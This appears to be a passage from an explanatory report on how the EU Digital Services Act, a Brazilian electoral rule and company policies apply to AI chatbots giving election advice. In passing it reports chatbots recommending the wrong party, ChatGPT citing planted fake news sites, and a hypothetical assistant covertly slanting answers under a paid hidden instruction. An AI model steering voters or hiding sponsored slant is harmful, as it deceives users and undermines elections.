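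The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. EPD expected the Commission to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December, so the answers on refusals, slanted explanations and undeclared purposes could still change.

These duties will not be in force for European elections and referendums before December 2027. Some assistants may be exempt for longer. Under a transitional rule restated in the Commission's draft, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 are covered only if their design later changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for assistants, because providers often replace the underlying models.

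### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The Digital Services Act sets rules for online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules.

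ChatGPT easily met the threshold. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU for the six months to the end of March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure had been 120.4 million the previous October.

The harder issue was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued that a service can meet this definition even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* later called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer users' questions by searching the web.

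Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, finds the classification defensible for a similar reason, since the Act allows search engines to present results in any format and many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. He expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with search functions once they have enough users. But he points out that lawmakers designed the Act for services that pass on other people's content, while a chatbot writes some of its own.

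The alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform, like a social network. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this could have helped OpenAI, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. Applying that protection to ChatGPT would have implied that the model's answers were someone else's material. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform in *Between search and platform*.

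### Whether the rules cover the conversation

The designation may not cover the conversations that matter most for voting advice. Stan, citing Politico, reports that asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but discussing whom to vote for may not.

Suppose Rosa lives in the EU and asks ChatGPT what Measure 4 would do. If ChatGPT searches the web, its choice of pages and its summary of them are part of the search service. If it instead answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could say no search took place. Both answers would appear in the same window and could have the same slant.

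Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue for wider coverage in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and its "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. The Commission's announcement gives them some support, since it says the Commission's new investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable. They also note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. However, they compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging.

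The gap may be smaller in practice than in law. In Anthropic's own test, its models searched the web for more than 90% of election questions. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, most of its answers about candidates and ballot measures will involve a search. Properly assessing the search function would also be hard without examining the model that writes the search queries and describes the results.

Nobody outside the Commission could settle the point when the designation was announced. Mast wrote two days later that the Commission had published only a short press release, not the decision.

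### Duties that don't require intent

OpenAI has until January 2027, four months from the notification, to meet the stricter duties. It must then assess the systemic risks ChatGPT poses, including those to electoral processes, and take steps to reduce them. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists annual independent audits, transparency reports and access for researchers among the other requirements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

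These duties apply to risks that arise from how the service works, so a regulator doesn't need to prove a secret instruction, a payment or a political motive. That makes the Act one of the few election rules that can address unintended political bias. A chatbot that repeatedly recommended the wrong party, as several did in the Dutch regulator's test, could pose a risk that its provider has to assess, even if the errors were an unintended result of training.

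The same applies to planted pages. ChatGPT cited sites posing as local news during the American midterms, and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this. If something similar happened in a European election, OpenAI would have to consider how its search function selects and ranks sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the Act names harm to media pluralism as a separate risk, so the assessment should also cover which publishers ChatGPT cites.

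The duty to assess risks doesn't require neutral answers. OpenAI could decide that a small bias on one city's rent measure isn't a systemic risk, and the auditors might agree. Bias in a national election, or across hundreds of local races, would be harder to dismiss. OpenAI also writes the assessment itself, so a dishonest company could leave out the steering. The audits and the Commission's powers to investigate are meant to make such omissions harder.

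Researcher access could fill some of the gaps that outside audits leave. Vetted researchers can request data that helps them study systemic risks or judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. They might ask how answers about a referendum differed between regions, or whether stored memories changed those answers. Auditors can't reliably measure either with test accounts. AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

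Researchers without that status can get only data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is much less useful for studying steering because most of the relevant conversations are private. Even vetted researchers depend on OpenAI to supply complete records, and they would have to ask for the right ones. For example, a request for citations might not reveal an instruction about the order of arguments.

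The Act will also require a public archive of the adverts that ChatGPT shows. Weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers could place adverts in ChatGPT across Europe. The archive should help people find political adverts disguised as commercial ones. It won't help them detect payments to slant ChatGPT's answers unless OpenAI treats the slanted answers as adverts and archives them.

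Search Engine Journal notes that a service that uses a recommender system must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. If this requirement covers how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources, an auditor could compare answers with and without personalisation. A difference would show that information about the user had affected the result, though not that anybody had planned it.

Missing the January deadline would bring a penalty only if the Commission decided to act, according to Mast. The designation isn't a finding that OpenAI has done anything wrong.

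The biggest limit on these duties is size, since they would apply to Shelfmate only if it reached 45 million monthly users in the EU. The strictest rules therefore don't cover small apps, whose owners have the least to lose by steering voters.

### A Brazilian rule for campaign chatbots

In a resolution for the 2024 local elections, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court required campaigns to disclose when they used chatbots or other synthetic content to communicate with voters. It also banned campaigns from simulating a conversation with a candidate or any other real person.

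That clause would bar the Civic Party from running a chatbot that pretended to be its candidate for mayor. It wouldn't cover a slanted answer that Shelfmate gave under its own name, because the clause concerned campaigns' own communications. The court can revise its rules before each election, so the 2024 wording may not match all the rules that applied in Brazil's October 2026 general election.

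### What the companies promise

Company policies can go further than the law, and companies can change them much faster. The companies' main promises concern voting recommendations, adverts and the instructions business customers may give a model.

Of the four large American companies, Google has restricted recommendations the most in its consumer product. It said in 2024 that it was limiting the election questions Gemini would answer, and Gemini declined seven of NPR's 37 questions before the 2026 midterms. But Gemini 3 Flash named a party for thousands of German voters in Atkinson and Saproza's study. A restriction in a consumer app doesn't necessarily apply when someone uses the model in another way. By contrast, xAI's Grok models never refused to recommend a party in the Japanese experiment.

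OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between. ChatGPT and Claude often begin by refusing or offering neutral information, but a user who persists can get a specific recommendation. This isn't necessarily a failure for the user. Taylor, for example, wanted advice from a progressive perspective and got it. But because an assistant's answers can change as a user persists, a test of several exchanges is better evidence of what it will do than the company's statement.

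The companies differ more clearly on adverts. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. It also said they wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as politics. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of adverts and advertisers wouldn't influence its replies. Google said in 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the new advertising regulation took full effect.

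A ban on political adverts wouldn't stop every political sponsor. A publisher could advertise a book against rent control as an ordinary product, and the advert might appear beside a conversation about moving house. Keeping adverts away from politics depends on a classifier recognising which conversations and products are political. Rosa's request for a book about housing would be hard to classify.

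Limits on business customers matter most for Shelfmate, because its owner writes the system prompt. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference. If Shelfmate ran on an OpenAI model, the Civic Party's paid instruction would almost certainly break those policies.

Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but relaxed it in September 2025. The revised policy forbids political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. A business could therefore build an openly conservative or socialist assistant on Claude. If a party paid for a hidden instruction, that would probably count as deception, though the owner might argue that an accurate summary that lists the costs first doesn't deceive anyone.

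xAI's most useful promise is the one it made after the "white genocide" incident, to publish Grok's system prompts. But these tell readers nothing about a prompt that another business writes for an app built on Grok.

| Promise | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The assistant won't recommend a candidate | Anyone, by asking repeatedly and in different ways |
| Adverts carry labels | Users can spot some failures, and the EU archive will help with ChatGPT |
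| Adverts don't influence answers | Mainly the company, with auditors and vetted researchers gaining some access to ChatGPT in the EU |
| Published system prompts are complete | Only the company and anyone it gives access to |
| Business customers don't add hidden political instructions | The customer, and the model's developer if it monitors their use |

The last promise is the hardest for the public to check. A developer could scan system prompts for the names of parties and candidates, but an instruction to favour one publisher's housing books would look commercial. Customers also have legitimate reasons to keep their prompts private. Rosa can test whether Shelfmate will recommend a candidate, but she may not know whose model it runs on, so she can't tell which company's rules its owner agreed to follow.
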